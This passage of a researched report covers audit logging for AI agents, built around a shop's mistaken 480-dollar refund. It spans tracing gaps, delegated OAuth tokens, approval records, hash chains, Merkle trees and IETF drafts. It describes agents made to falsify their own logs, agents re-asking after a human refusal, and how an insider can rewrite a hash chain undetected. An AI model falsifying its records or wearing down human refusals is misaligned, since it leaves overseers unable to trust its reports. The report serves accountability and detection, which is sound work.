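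Reading decrypted traffic also captures prompts and personal data, possibly from programs whose developers deliberately left content capture off. The shop would need to apply the same access rules to this record as to recorded prompts. It would probably be most useful to instrument the payment tool properly and use eBPF to look for actions that nobody thought to instrument.

### Detecting a gap

OpenTelemetry's identifiers are random by default, so a missing span leaves no gap in the numbering. The shop can add its own sequence numbers. If the agent's program numbers every step of a task and the stored spans are numbered 1 to 6 and 8, the span for step 7 is missing. To detect missing spans at the end of a task, the shop also has to record the total number of steps. Numbering the tasks would reveal a missing trace, including one that sampling removed. Numbering won't reveal actions that the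 program doesn't detect, though, because they never get a number.

An ordinary trace contains some clues that records are missing. Three of the support agent's model calls ended with the reason `tool_calls`, so at least three calls to tools or other agents should follow. If the trace shows only the order lookup and the policy agent, at least one call is missing, and a reader can see this even without recorded content. If content was recorded, the reader can also compare the tool call identifiers in the last model call's input with the spans.

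When one company calls another, comparing their records can reveal gaps. The payment company's span lists `82f6` as its parent, so if the shop can't produce `82f6`, the shop's record is incomplete. A missing server span is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the request never arrived, that the payment company doesn't trace its calls, or that it lost the span. If both companies followed the same decision not to sample the call, neither has a span to compare.

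The payment company's accounts don't depend on tracing, so the shop can check its traces against them. If the accounts list 1,000 refunds for a day on which the shop kept every trace, and the shop has 997 payment spans, three are missing. The shop should match individual refund numbers rather than just compare totals, because a duplicate span could hide a missing one. This check would find missing payment spans but probably not missing order lookup spans.

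Tracing software can also report its own losses. OpenTelemetry's *Self-Observability Dashboard* shows whether a program is dropping telemetry, how long its exports take and whether its queues are filling up. These metrics are experimental, and the operator has to switch them on. The collector also counts the data it accepts, refuses and sends. These metrics can't identify which span was lost, but a record of no drops on the day of the refund would support the shop's claim that its trace is complete. The shop would have to keep the metrics for as long as it keeps the trace.

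OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) explains that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. It describes a system in which events pass through a processing stage into storage, and one transfer silently drops some of them while every service stays available and error rates remain low. Counting events before and after each transfer would expose the loss.

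Monitoring can also miss part of a system from the start. In IT Brew's *Green dashboards during outages could mean gaps within an environment*, Cory Minton of the monitoring company Splunk recommends creating problems on purpose to check that the dashboards react. The shop could run a test refund with known steps every hour and raise an alarm if the stored trace lacks any of them.

None of these checks would settle whether a manager approved the 480-dollar payment, because most payments have no approval, so a missing one looks normal. The shop could instead record an approval status on every payment, including "not required". A missing status would then indicate a fault in the record, and "not required" would show that the shop's rules let the agent pay without asking anyone.

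## Tying an action to an agent, a person and a permission

Marking a payment's approval as "not required" doesn't establish which agent made the payment or who allowed that agent to pay. The agent's name on the refund's root span doesn't establish this either, because the shop's own program supplies the name, and nothing in OpenTelemetry's conventions checks it or the agent's identifier. If a developer had been testing another agent under the same name that afternoon, the span would look the same.

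### What the trace would have to name

| To be named | In the refund | On the standard agent and model spans | What an outsider could check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent and version | Support agent, 2.3.0 | Yes, as supplied by the program | A credential issued to that agent |
| Model | `gpt-4-0613` | Yes, if recorded | The provider's record of the same response |
| Instructions | The shop's standing text | Only with content capture | A dated copy kept outside the tracing tool |
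| Operator | The shop | No | The account that the payment company charged |
| User | The customer | No | The shop's login records |
| Person who gave permission | The manager | No | The log of the server that granted it |
| Permission used | To pay refunds | No | The token that the agent presented |
| Approval | None required | No | The rule that made it unnecessary |

When someone asks a personal assistant to book a flight, that person is both the user and the one who gives permission. With a shop's agent, these are different people, because a customer can't authorise the agent to spend the shop's money. A record with a single "user" field would therefore leave out either the customer or the manager who gave permission.

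Many agents have no credential of their own. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey by the software company Gravitee in which 21.9 per cent of organisations treated agents as independent identities and 45.6 per cent ran them on shared API keys. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with its requests. If the support agent, the nightly payment run and two developers all use the same key, the payment company can't tell them apart. *Back to the Future*, a post by staff of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns of the same problem when people share their passwords with agents or let agents run under their accounts.

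SPIFFE is a standard that gives running programs better credentials. Its reference software, SPIRE, checks properties of a program, such as which packaged version is running, before it issues a short-lived certificate. Otsuka and colleagues point out that these checks cover the agent's container but not its instructions or its next action, so the support agent could have had a valid certificate and still picked the wrong order.

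### Delegating a permission step by step

OAuth is a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to a service without handing over a password. An authorisation server issues an access token, which the program presents with each request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a proposed internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade one token for another.

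They distinguish impersonation from delegation. If the agent impersonates the manager, the payment server sees only the manager. If she delegates to it, the server sees that the agent is acting for her. With delegation, and assuming that the payment company accepts tokens from the shop's authorisation server, the refund could go like this:

1. The manager signs in to the authorisation server and allows the support agent to read orders and pay refunds. The server gives the agent a token with both permissions.
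2. When the model asks for the payment, the agent's program sends that token back as the `subject_token`, which represents the manager. It adds its own token, the `actor_token`, and asks for a new one that covers only refunds and works only at the payment server.
3. The authorisation server checks both tokens against its policy and issues the new token. The one in Jones and colleagues' example is valid for one minute.
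4. The agent calls `issue_refund` with the new token. The payment server checks it and can record both names.

The decoded token might contain the following (all values are invented):

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://pay.example.com/mcp",
  "client_id": "shop_support_app",
  "sub": "manager_17",
  "act": { "sub": "support_agent" },
  "scope": "refunds:pay",
  "jti": "tok_93f2",
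  "iat": 1794322800,
  "exp": 1794322860
}
```

The `sub` field identifies the manager, and `act`, short for actor, identifies the agent. `jti` is the token's own identifier, and `aud` names the only server that should accept the token. The token can prove that the agent was allowed to pay refunds, but not that this refund was correct. The overpayment was within the agent's permission because the scope allows refunds in general and 480 dollars was below the shop's 500-dollar limit.

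If the support agent passes work to the policy agent, and that agent needs to read the order, another exchange can produce a nested claim:

```json
"act": {
  "sub": "policy_agent",
  "act": { "sub": "support_agent" }
}
```

The outermost name is the current actor. A service may use that name to decide on access, but under the standard, earlier names are for information only.

The nested names are unreliable as evidence. The authorisation server signs the finished token, so nobody can alter it unnoticed, but the signature doesn't prove that every listed agent took part. A server that fails to check whether two tokens belong together could combine the manager's permission from one task with an agent from another. Some servers also add a new layer each time the same agent exchanges a token, so three names may represent only two agents. A token may also have no `act` claim, since including one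 is up to the authorisation server and its policy.

Jones and colleagues describe a token exchange as a one-time event that doesn't tightly link the old token to the new one. If the manager withdraws her permission, a token the agent already has may keep working until it expires. An investigator who finds a payment made after she withdrew it needs to know when the server issued the token.

### Writing the token to a span

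The shop should never store the token itself in a trace, because anyone who can read the trace could use it while it remains valid. Its identifier is enough. Both companies would have to define their own attributes for it:

```
tools/call issue_refund          CLIENT   82f6   shop
│    shop.auth.token_id          tok_93f2
│    shop.approval.status        not_required
│    shop.approval.rule          refunds_under_500
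│
└─ tools/call issue_refund       SERVER   39de   payment company
     pay.auth.token_id           tok_93f2
     pay.auth.subject            manager_17
     pay.auth.actor              support_agent
     pay.auth.scope              refunds:pay
```

If the shop had required an approval, its span could also carry the identifier of the approval record.

The token identifier on the shop's span is just another value that a program supplied. It becomes useful when the insurer can find the same identifier in the authorisation server's log and on the payment company's span. The shop controls its own span and the server's log, but not the payment company's span. That span also links the token to the trace identifier, which has no signature of its own. OAuth lets servers keep the token format private, so some programs can't read the tokens they use. Both companies can then record a hash, a short code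 computed from the token, instead of the identifier.

An ordinary token proves only that the caller had a copy of it. With DPoP, an addition to OAuth, the caller also signs each request with a private key. A payment company that kept the signature would have much better evidence that the call came from a program with the support agent's key, rather than from someone who found the token in a log.

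### Where MCP's rules help and stop short

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to reject any token that wasn't issued for it, and forbids passing a client's token on to another service. The payment server therefore can't use the shop's token at the bank and needs a separate one from the bank's side, which prevents it from posing as the support agent. But unless the second token also contains the earlier names, the bank's record begins with the payment company, and an investigator has to match the two calls by time, amount or trace identifier.

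These rules don't apply to every tool. Under the Model Context Protocol's draft text, authorisation is optional, and servers that communicate over standard input and output take their credentials from the environment. The order lookup is one of these servers and may well use one database password for every customer. If so, the database's log won't show whose request caused a query.

An agent can also accumulate permissions. It may start with permission to read orders and ask for more when it needs to pay. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, the protocol's July 2026 version clarifies that clients should keep the permissions they requested earlier when they ask for new ones. This saves the user from approving the same access twice. But a token with several permissions doesn't show which one a particular call relied on, so the payment server should record that separately.

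A more basic gap, according to Otsuka and colleagues, is that an MCP tool call has no verifiable reference to the consent, policy check or chain of people and agents that justified it. They also write that no deployed protocol can prove which person authorised which agent's action at the third or fourth step of a delegation chain. The refund involves only one manager, one agent and one payment server, so existing OAuth tools could probably cover it if the two companies agreed on how to use them.

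### Proposals by Chan and South

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses three measures that could help governments and others learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used.

An agent identifier accompanies some of the agent's outputs, for instance in a request header. It can show only that the sender is an AI agent, or it can identify the particular agent. It can also come with an "agent card" that describes the underlying system, the instance's goals and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. A payment company could refuse requests that lack an identifier.

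Real-time monitoring software checks an agent's actions as they happen and can stop them. Chan and colleagues suggest pausing transactions above a certain size until the company running the agent has verified the user's approval, much as banks suspend suspicious payments. Monitoring doesn't require storing the conversation, so a company could use it where customers object to logs. The shop's 500-dollar limit didn't pause the refund, though a 100-dollar limit would have.

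Activity logs record inputs and outputs for later investigation. Both the agent's operator and the tool's provider can keep the logs. Chan and colleagues argue that logs may have to outlast the agent, because some harm appears late. They ask for more research before these measures become compulsory.

A year later, South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, drew on subsequent work by Chan and others on agent IDs and worked out how a person could delegate authority to an agent. Their design has three tokens. A user ID token describes the person, and an agent-ID token describes the agent and perhaps its limitations. A delegation token refers to the other two and specifies what the agent may do and when the permission ends. It can also include an address where services report the agent's actions.

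The person signs the delegation token. In the token exchange above, the insurer has to rely on the shop's authorisation server to confirm that the manager agreed. With her signature, the insurer could check her agreement directly, provided that only she controlled the key. If the shop kept the key for her, the signature would add much less.

South and colleagues also consider how to turn a person's wishes into enforceable limits. They separate permission to use a resource, such as a payment tool, from permission to do a task, such as "refund what the customer asked for". Ordinary software can reliably enforce limits on resources, but plain-language instructions are too open to interpretation to rely on alone. They propose having a language model translate the instructions into formal rules, which the person reviews before they take effect. Even with this review, the manager would have approved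 a rule that let the agent use the payment tool, and that rule wouldn't have stopped the 480 dollar refund.

### Standards work in 2026

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) is a proposal that would require systems to check the whole delegation chain and make sure that no step grants more permissions than the delegator has.

Two drafts from 2026 deal with the `act` claim. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, observes that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to use it across token types. The draft would give each field one meaning: `client_id` for the registered program, `sub` for whoever gave permission, and the name inside `act` for whoever is using that permission. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose six profiles for chains of actors. Some profiles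 disclose every actor, while others disclose only part of the chain so that a supplier needn't reveal all its subcontractors. Both are individual drafts with no force as standards. McGuinness's was due to expire on 1 November 2026 unless renewed, and Prasad and colleagues' on 17 December.

In February 2026, NIST asked for comments on a possible project to demonstrate existing identity standards with agents (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). It asked, among other things, how to tie an agent's actions to a person's authorisation so that nobody can plausibly deny them later. The first phase would cover agents inside companies and leave out external agents from untrusted sources.

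The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk announcement (Galluzzo, 2026). In November, the NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible, still listed the project's status as "Soliciting Comments" on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). It had released a summary of the responses but not yet a draft project description. NIST therefore has no standard for agent identity yet, and any vendor that claims to follow one is wrong.

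### A person's approval as a record

Suppose the shop had required approval for refunds above 100 dollars and the manager had clicked "Approve". A span with the status "approved" would make her look responsible, but whether that is fair depends on what her screen showed. If the request read "Refund order 5530?", she had no way to notice the mistake. If it showed that the customer had asked for 48 dollars, that the agent proposed 480 and that the customer had another order for 48, she should have caught it.

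The shop therefore needs to keep the request as she saw it. A template and a list of values may not be enough, since the shop may change the template later. SpruceID, a company that sells identity software, recommended in its comments to NIST that requests for extra permission make sense out of context, so people can review and audit them later. This would also help the manager, who has to decide without reading the whole conversation.

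The record should also list her options. She might have been able to correct the amount, ask the customer or pass the request to a colleague. If her only alternative was to cancel the whole task and leave the customer without a refund, her approval means less. The record should also show whether refusing worked, because some agents respond to a refusal by asking again in different words. A record that keeps only the final "yes" would hide the earlier refusals.

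The time she took on a request is useful but easy to misread. Two seconds is too short to read a long request but enough to compare two amounts on a clear screen. Ten minutes may mean careful thought or a phone call. The number of requests she handled helps to interpret the time. If she handled 300 in an hour, she had 12 seconds for each on average, and the shop knew or could have known that.

The payment must also match what was approved. The shop can give each approval an identifier, store the exact order and amount with it, and refuse any payment that differs. Otherwise the agent could get approval for 48 dollars and then pay 480, and the trace would contain a genuine approval next to an unapproved payment. When the payment company asks for confirmation through MCP, it usually sees only what the shop's program sends back, so the shop would have to supply separate proof that a manager answered,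 for example from her login.

### Objections and replies

Privacy is the most serious objection to collecting all this. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents handle much of a person's life, records about the agents are also records about that person, which governments or companies could use for surveillance. A shop could also use approval times to rank its managers by speed. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting less for low-risk activities and limiting who can see identifiable records. In the refund example, the payment company needs only the code `manager_17`. The shop can keep the list matching codes to people and open it for a specific dispute.

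Otsuka and colleagues note that even when a credential hides its contents, each check reveals that someone asked for it and when. Investigators want to link these events across companies, but privacy requires that nobody be able to. Otsuka and colleagues know of no system that meets both needs, so someone has to decide which actions justify a linked record. Payments are an easier case than most because the companies already keep records of them.

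A token exchange before every tool call adds a request to the authorisation server and another way to fail. Managing credentials also takes staff, which a large company has but a small one may not, so the small company's agents may be shut out however well they behave. Otsuka and colleagues add that employees whose agents don't qualify may simply run them outside the approved systems, where nobody logs anything. NIST similarly argues that the secure way to run an agent should be the easy way. The shop could start with its payment tool and leave order lookups on a simpler system.

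Approvals can also shift blame onto the person who approves. The shop gets a signed record that the manager agreed, and she takes responsibility for a choice that a model made and that she had seconds to check. NIST describes how people who get too many approval requests learn to click "allow" without thinking, which undermines the accountability that approvals should provide. South and colleagues call this "prompt fatigue" and recommend fixed rules for routine cases, with requests only for rare or sensitive ones.

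Another suggestion in NIST's post is to have people approve a plan in advance, which reduces the number of interruptions. Approving the plan wouldn't have helped here, because the mistake was in one step, not in the plan.

A fuller record gives her some protection. If it shows an unclear request, no way to change the amount and 300 requests an hour, it suggests that whoever designed the process is responsible. But the record only helps if she or her representative can obtain it, and the shop has little reason to volunteer it.

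## Making later changes to a record detectable

A fuller record protects the manager only if nobody edits it before she or the insurer sees it. The shop's program writes the trace, the shop's collector forwards it, and the shop's account stores it, so someone at the shop may be able to change it at each stage.

A forger would gain little by changing the amount, because the payment company has its own record of the 480 dollars. The text that passed between the agents is a better target. The supplier of the policy agent can argue that the shop never told its agent that the customer wanted 48 dollars. A shop employee could add that fact to the request in the stored trace, and the supplier would then seem to have approved the refund despite being told what the customer wanted. The supplier deletes its own traces after 14 days, so the edited version may soon be the only one left.

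In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found no record that an outsider could check without trusting the agent's own software. Three frameworks kept a log that accepts only new entries, and one added a checksum, but the agent's software wrote both the logs and the checksum. A language model made these judgments from the source code. A model from another vendor agreed on 15 of the 16 frameworks and also found no such record.

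### Does OpenTelemetry sign or hash spans?

Programs send spans in the OpenTelemetry Protocol (OTLP) format. OpenTelemetry's *OTLP Specification 1.4.0* covers the encoding, transport and delivery of telemetry. Imandra's *Opentelemetry_proto.Trace*, which documents code generated from the format's definition, lists the fields of a span as of 2024. None of these fields is for a signature or a hash.

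A developer could store a signature in an ordinary attribute, but collectors routinely change spans, for example to remove an email address. A signature over the whole span then no longer matches, and a reader can't tell the redaction from a forgery.

### A hash chain

SHA-256, the usual hash function, produces a 32-byte hash from data of any length. The same data always gives the same hash, even a tiny change gives a very different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Storing a hash next to each record isn't enough to reveal edits, because whoever edits the record can also replace the hash.

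In a hash chain, each hash also covers the previous one:

```
H(n) = SHA-256( record n, H(n−1) )
```

Suppose the shop keeps four records of the refund in a chain, and the employee changes the second. A verifier checks each entry by recomputing its hash from the record and the previous entry's stored hash. The hashes here are invented and shortened.

| Entry | Record | Original hash | Employee changes record 2 | Employee also replaces hash 2 | Employee replaces hashes 2 to 4 |
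| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Lookup returned two orders | `a91c` | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 2 | Request to approve order 5530 | `4be7` | **Fails** | Passes | Passes |
| 3 | Policy agent approved | `d20f` | Passes | **Fails** | Passes |
| 4 | Payment of 480 dollars | `73b5` | Passes | Passes | Passes, but the hash is now `1f60` |

Repairing one entry makes the check fail at the next one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, uses a chain like this, and its verification reports the first break.

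As the last column shows, an employee who recomputes every hash from the edited record onwards produces a chain that passes every check. A computer can do this for a million short records in seconds. She could also delete the last two entries, since the shorter chain is still valid. Someone outside the shop can detect both by keeping a copy of the last hash and the number of entries.

Zhao (2026) writes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a chain anchored with an independent party exposes later edits. The idea is much older than AI agents, and Zhao cites Schneier and Kelsey's work on secure audit logs (1999) and Crosby and Wallach's on tamper-evident logging (2009).

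### A Merkle tree

A hash chain is inefficient for checking a single record. To check one payment in a log of a million records, the insurer has to trace it to the last hash, which requires every later entry, or at least a hash of each.

A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing records in pairs. The shop's eight spans for the refund would make this tree:

```
                        root
              ┌──────────┴──────────┐
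            h1–4                  h5–8
         ┌────┴────┐           ┌────┴────┐
       h1–2      h3–4        h5–6      h7–8
       ┌─┴─┐     ┌─┴─┐       ┌─┴─┐     ┌─┴─┐
      h1   h2   h3   h4     h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The payment is span 7. To prove that it belongs to the tree, the shop gives the insurer the span and three hashes: `h8`, `h5–6` and `h1–4`. The insurer hashes the span to get `h7`, combines it in turn with `h8`, `h5–6` and `h1–4`, and compares the result with the root. If anyone has changed the payment span since the shop computed that root, the two don't match.

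Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Twenty levels hold 2^20, or 1,048,576, records, so proving that a log of a million records contains a particular one takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. The insurer sees none of the other customers' records.

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, made such trees common on the web. An observer who saved an old root can also use a proof from the log to check that the current tree contains the old one unchanged, which means that entries have only been added.

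### An outside witness

The shop can rebuild a hash tree as easily as a hash chain after editing the log, so someone else has to keep the root. The shop can send the root to the insurer every night, since it is only 32 bytes and contains no customer data. When the dispute begins three months later, the shop can't produce an edited log that matches the root the insurer already has.

The shop can still edit a record before the next root is published. An employee who notices the overpayment that afternoon has until the evening to rewrite the request to the policy agent. Publishing roots more often shortens this window.

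*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes using a blockchain as the witness, with sensitive material kept off it. It notes that a log in the operator's own systems may provide evidence of tampering but still requires trust in the operator. A blockchain isn't essential, though, because emailing the root to the insurer serves the same purpose in a dispute between the insurer and the shop.

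A dishonest witness that serves many companies could show different roots to different people. Several witnesses can prevent this by signing the same root. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) traces this method to CoSi, a 2016 protocol in which a diverse group of witnesses validates a statement before anyone relies on it.

### An unchanged record can still be false

Dai and colleagues tested whether a hash chain shows that an agent's records are accurate. They added one to aider, a programming agent, and made the agent write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, because it only detects changes made after a record is written.

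Records can also omit events when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, another programming agent, rejects a reply in which the model requests several tools at once, and its record contains neither the reply nor the rejection. Replies rejected for this or one other reason were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model. Each record looked orderly, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had kept a second record outside the agent.

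Zhao proves that signatures and outside witnesses can't show whether an agent left an action out of its log. Two versions of the same day at a shop illustrate why. In the first, the agent makes two payments, both with permission. In the second, it also makes a third payment without permission and doesn't log it. The log, its signatures and the roots that the witness holds are identical in both versions. Anyone who sees only these has to reach the same conclusion about both days, and so can't safely conclude that every payment had permission.

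Such a claim is easier to disprove than to prove. A single payment in the payment company's log disproves it if a complete list of permissions doesn't cover that payment. To support the claim, the insurer needs an independent record that would have shown any unauthorised payment.

Dai and colleagues' second record was a ledger of what passed between the agent's program, its model and its surroundings. When they checked the ledger and the agent's own records against each other, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. On another set of runs, without the ledger, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49 per cent of altered records and 5 per cent of unaltered ones. Human readers, judging by majority, flagged 37 per cent of altered records and 10 per cent of unaltered ones.

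If the shop keeps both the agent's record and the ledger, comparing them can reveal faulty software but not dishonesty, because the shop could edit both. In the runs with the 66 alterations, the model provider's stored copy of every call matched the ledger exactly. A provider that keeps such copies could serve as a second source outside the shop, at least for what the model received and wrote.

A chain also can't show when an event happened. The times in its records come from the shop's clock, and the witness can confirm only that a record existed by the time the root arrived. The shop could pay at two o'clock, write an approval at six and backdate it to half past one. The payment company could prevent this by paying only after it receives proof that a witness has the approval.

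### Deleting personal data but keeping the proof

Hash chains seem to conflict with deletion. If a record contains a customer's email address, removing the address changes the record and breaks the chain.

The shop can avoid this by putting only a hash of the address in the chain and storing the address elsewhere. A plain hash isn't safe enough, because someone can hash likely values until one matches. There are only 50,000 possible refunds of up to 500 dollars in whole cents, and a computer can try them all in well under a second. The shop therefore adds a salt, a long random value that nobody can guess:

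```
commitment = SHA-256( salt, "ana@example.com" )
```

1. For each sensitive value, the shop generates a new salt and computes the commitment.
2. The commitment goes into the chained record. The value and its salt go into a separate store.
3. If the insurer needs the value, the shop gives her both, and she checks that they produce the commitment.
4. To delete the value, the shop erases both it and the salt, including any backups. The commitment stays, so the chain still verifies, but nobody can use it to test guesses.

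Commitments also solve the earlier problem of proving what a placeholder replaced. The trace can contain the commitment instead of `[EMAIL]`, and anyone with the salt and the email address can confirm the match. The shop should commit to each value separately so that it can delete the customer's email address and still prove the amount and the order number.

Existing designs use similar methods. In *aiAuthZ*, the shop would clear encrypted content but keep the log's rows, so the chain would stay intact. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, want future standards to let companies register only a hash of a conversation and keep the text elsewhere. They warn that registration still reveals that an interaction took place and when.

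A dishonest operator could delete evidence and call it a privacy measure. The shop, for example, could erase the help article that misled the model. The chain would show that something had been there, but not what. The shop should therefore record each deletion as a new entry in the chain, with the person responsible and the rule that required it.

### Signed receipts for agent actions

A signed receipt is a statement about a single action, such as the payment, with a digital signature that others can check. Its value depends mostly on who has the signing key.

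In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the agent signs a receipt for every tool call. If the model claims that a tool returned five results and the receipt lists three, the software detects the mismatch. This helps catch a model that makes things up, but it doesn't protect the insurer from the shop, which controls the software and its signing key.

Figuera gives the key to the service that receives the call. In his protocol, Sello, the refund would work like this:

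1. The support agent calls the payment company with an access token that contains the public encryption key of the agent's owner.
2. The payment company pays the refund. It then writes a receipt with the kind of action, hashes of the request and the result, the status and the time.
3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key and sends it to a public log based on a Merkle tree.
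4. The owner later finds the receipt by a hash of the token, checks the signature and the log's proof, and decrypts it.

On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28. The signed receipt is 467 bytes long, whatever the size of the request. Figuera used a simulated log inside the same program, so the timings don't include the time needed to reach a real one. He suggests sending receipts in the background, after the service has answered the agent.

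Sello protects an agent's owner from whoever operates the agent. In the refund example the shop is both owner and operator, so Sello suits the insurer less well. The shop can't forge the payment company's receipt, but only the shop can decrypt it. The insurer could use the token to find the receipts in the log and then ask the shop to decrypt each one.

The log may also fail to return every matching receipt, and an agent that acts without calling any participating service leaves no receipts. Figuera admits that no service had adopted Sello and that services have little reason to adopt it. He compares it with seven other schemes and says that none of them has the receiving service sign. That claim seems too strict for Signet, since he also reports that its MCP servers sign responses with their own keys.

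### Drafts at the IETF

Several IETF drafts of 2026 cover agent records, most of them individual drafts, which anyone can submit.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines a common record format with a SHA-256 chain and optional signatures. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) packs a chained log into an archive with a signature and a small program that verifies it. An insurer should get that program from somewhere other than the shop, because an altered version could report an altered log as valid. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) focuses on signed evidence that an action was authorised.

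Other drafts build on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), an IETF effort that began with software supply chains. A company signs a statement and registers it with a transparency service, which adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt. According to Kühlewind and Birkholz, the company can then no longer deny that the record existed with that content. They still cited the SCITT architecture as a draft in September 2026. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) applies SCITT to agents and requires someone independent of the operator to keep the evidence.

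Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a broader design in which the user's software, the agent and each service write separate records with shared identifiers, and an independent auditing service signs and registers them. A record can also include attestation, which is evidence of what software was running and how it was configured. They acknowledge that none of this helps if a service refuses to record what happened or if everyone involved colludes.

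*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) has got furthest. An IETF working group adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version in September. Zhao quotes the new version's requirement that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident", but notes that its minimum fields include the action an agent requested and leave out the arguments. A record could therefore meet that minimum and pass every integrity check without containing the 480 dollars.

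| Draft | Standing | Expiry date unless renewed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stone | Individual | 18 September 2026 |
| Sharif | Individual | 29 September 2026 |
| Emirdag | Individual | 15 October 2026 |
| Munoz | Individual | 19 January 2027 |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Individual | 11 March 2027 |
| Kasselman and colleagues | Working group draft since September | Replaced by the group's version |

The IETF may also set up a group specifically for this subject. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) asked for a meeting to form one. The request was still at the proposal stage in late May.

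### One pipeline or two?

A company that wants protected records can extend the OpenTelemetry system it already has or build a separate audit log.

The main advantage of a single pipeline is that developers instrument each action once. The audit record and the debugging trace then share names, identifiers and times, so an investigator can easily trace a payment to the model call that requested it. Engineers also look at traces every day, so they are likely to notice when recording stops. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the company behind the product they describe, take this approach in *Traccia*. Traccia turns OpenTelemetry traces into a ledger with SHA-256 hashes, and they argue that using separate tools leaves a gap between a company's rules and its evidence. A hash added at that stage can't protect a span from changes made before it reached the ledger, or restore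 a span that a full queue dropped.

One reason to keep an audit log separate from traces is that the two can handle recording failures differently. OpenTelemetry's libraries let the application continue when recording fails, which is right for debugging. An audit system can instead block the action. According to GitLab, OpenBao, a program that stores passwords and keys, denies a request if none of its configured audit logs can record it. A similar rule would prevent the shop from paying a refund that it had failed to record, but a full disk could then stop all refunds. A separate log can also keep every payment when the tracing system keeps only a sample of traces, and the shop can let fewer people read it.

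OpenTelemetry's developers have debated whether one system can do both. In October 2024, mlenkeit (2024) proposed a group to add audit logging, with guaranteed delivery and long retention. One reviewer suggested that an audit function might have to report an error to the application instead of failing silently. Another developer had already told mlenkeit that, as a rule, OpenTelemetry's interface never reports errors this way, so the proposal left the change out. Another participant worried that collectors could alter attributes that should stay fixed. On 30 October 2025, the project's governance committee declined to form the group. It considered audit logging within the project's scope but didn't have the people to support it, and advised the proposers to continue on their own.

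*Add initial audit logging pipeline (API, SDK, OTLP exporter, and autoconfigure)* (hilmarf, 2026) is a Java prototype published in April 2026 in a separate copy of OpenTelemetry's code. Its audit records have their own interface, which returns receipts and can report failed deliveries, but they still travel over OTLP. An operator can switch off their export with one setting, `otel.audit.exporter=none`, so an auditor would want a record of that setting too. In May, MJarmo (2026) worked on a Go version with integrity checks. Neither had become part of OpenTelemetry by then.

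The prototypes suggest a sensible compromise, in which the two kinds of record share a format but are sent separately. The shop should already be saving a short record before each payment. This record could contain the order, amount, token identifier and approval status, and the shop could refuse to pay unless it had been saved. After the payment, the shop could add an entry with the result. Both entries would go into a Merkle tree whose root the insurer receives. They would also contain the trace and span identifiers and a salted hash of the model's messages, so the ordinary trace could hold the detail and the insurer could check whether anyone had changed it.

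Companies would still have to agree on how to pass those identifiers to one another. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest extending W3C's trace context with identity, delegation and permissions, but they leave open how the extension should relate to OpenTelemetry.

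## What laws and standards require to be logged

The shop could build a protected record of its payments, but the European Union's AI Act probably doesn't require one. The Act's logging duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, and an agent that handles refunds almost certainly isn't among them.

### Which agents count as high-risk

The EU AI Act doesn't mention agents, so their status depends on what they do. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes two groups of high-risk AI. Annex I covers AI used as a safety component in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education, law enforcement, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. Refunds aren't on the list. A shop that uses an agent to handle them must still tell customers that they are dealing with an AI, but it can do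 that without keeping a trace.

The support agent would fall under Annex III if it also assessed customers' creditworthiness and decided who may pay in instalments. An agent that only looked for payment fraud would not, because the Act exempts fraud detection from the entry on credit.

Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) describes developers' agents as "probably high-risk". That is true of the article's examples, such as agents that filter job applications or triage emergency calls, but not of agents in general. The article is more convincing on Article 6(3), which exempts systems that don't materially influence a decision. An agent that grants or refuses credit by itself would be unlikely to qualify.

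None of the high-risk duties apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, 16 and 12 months later than originally planned.

### What Article 12 asks of a log

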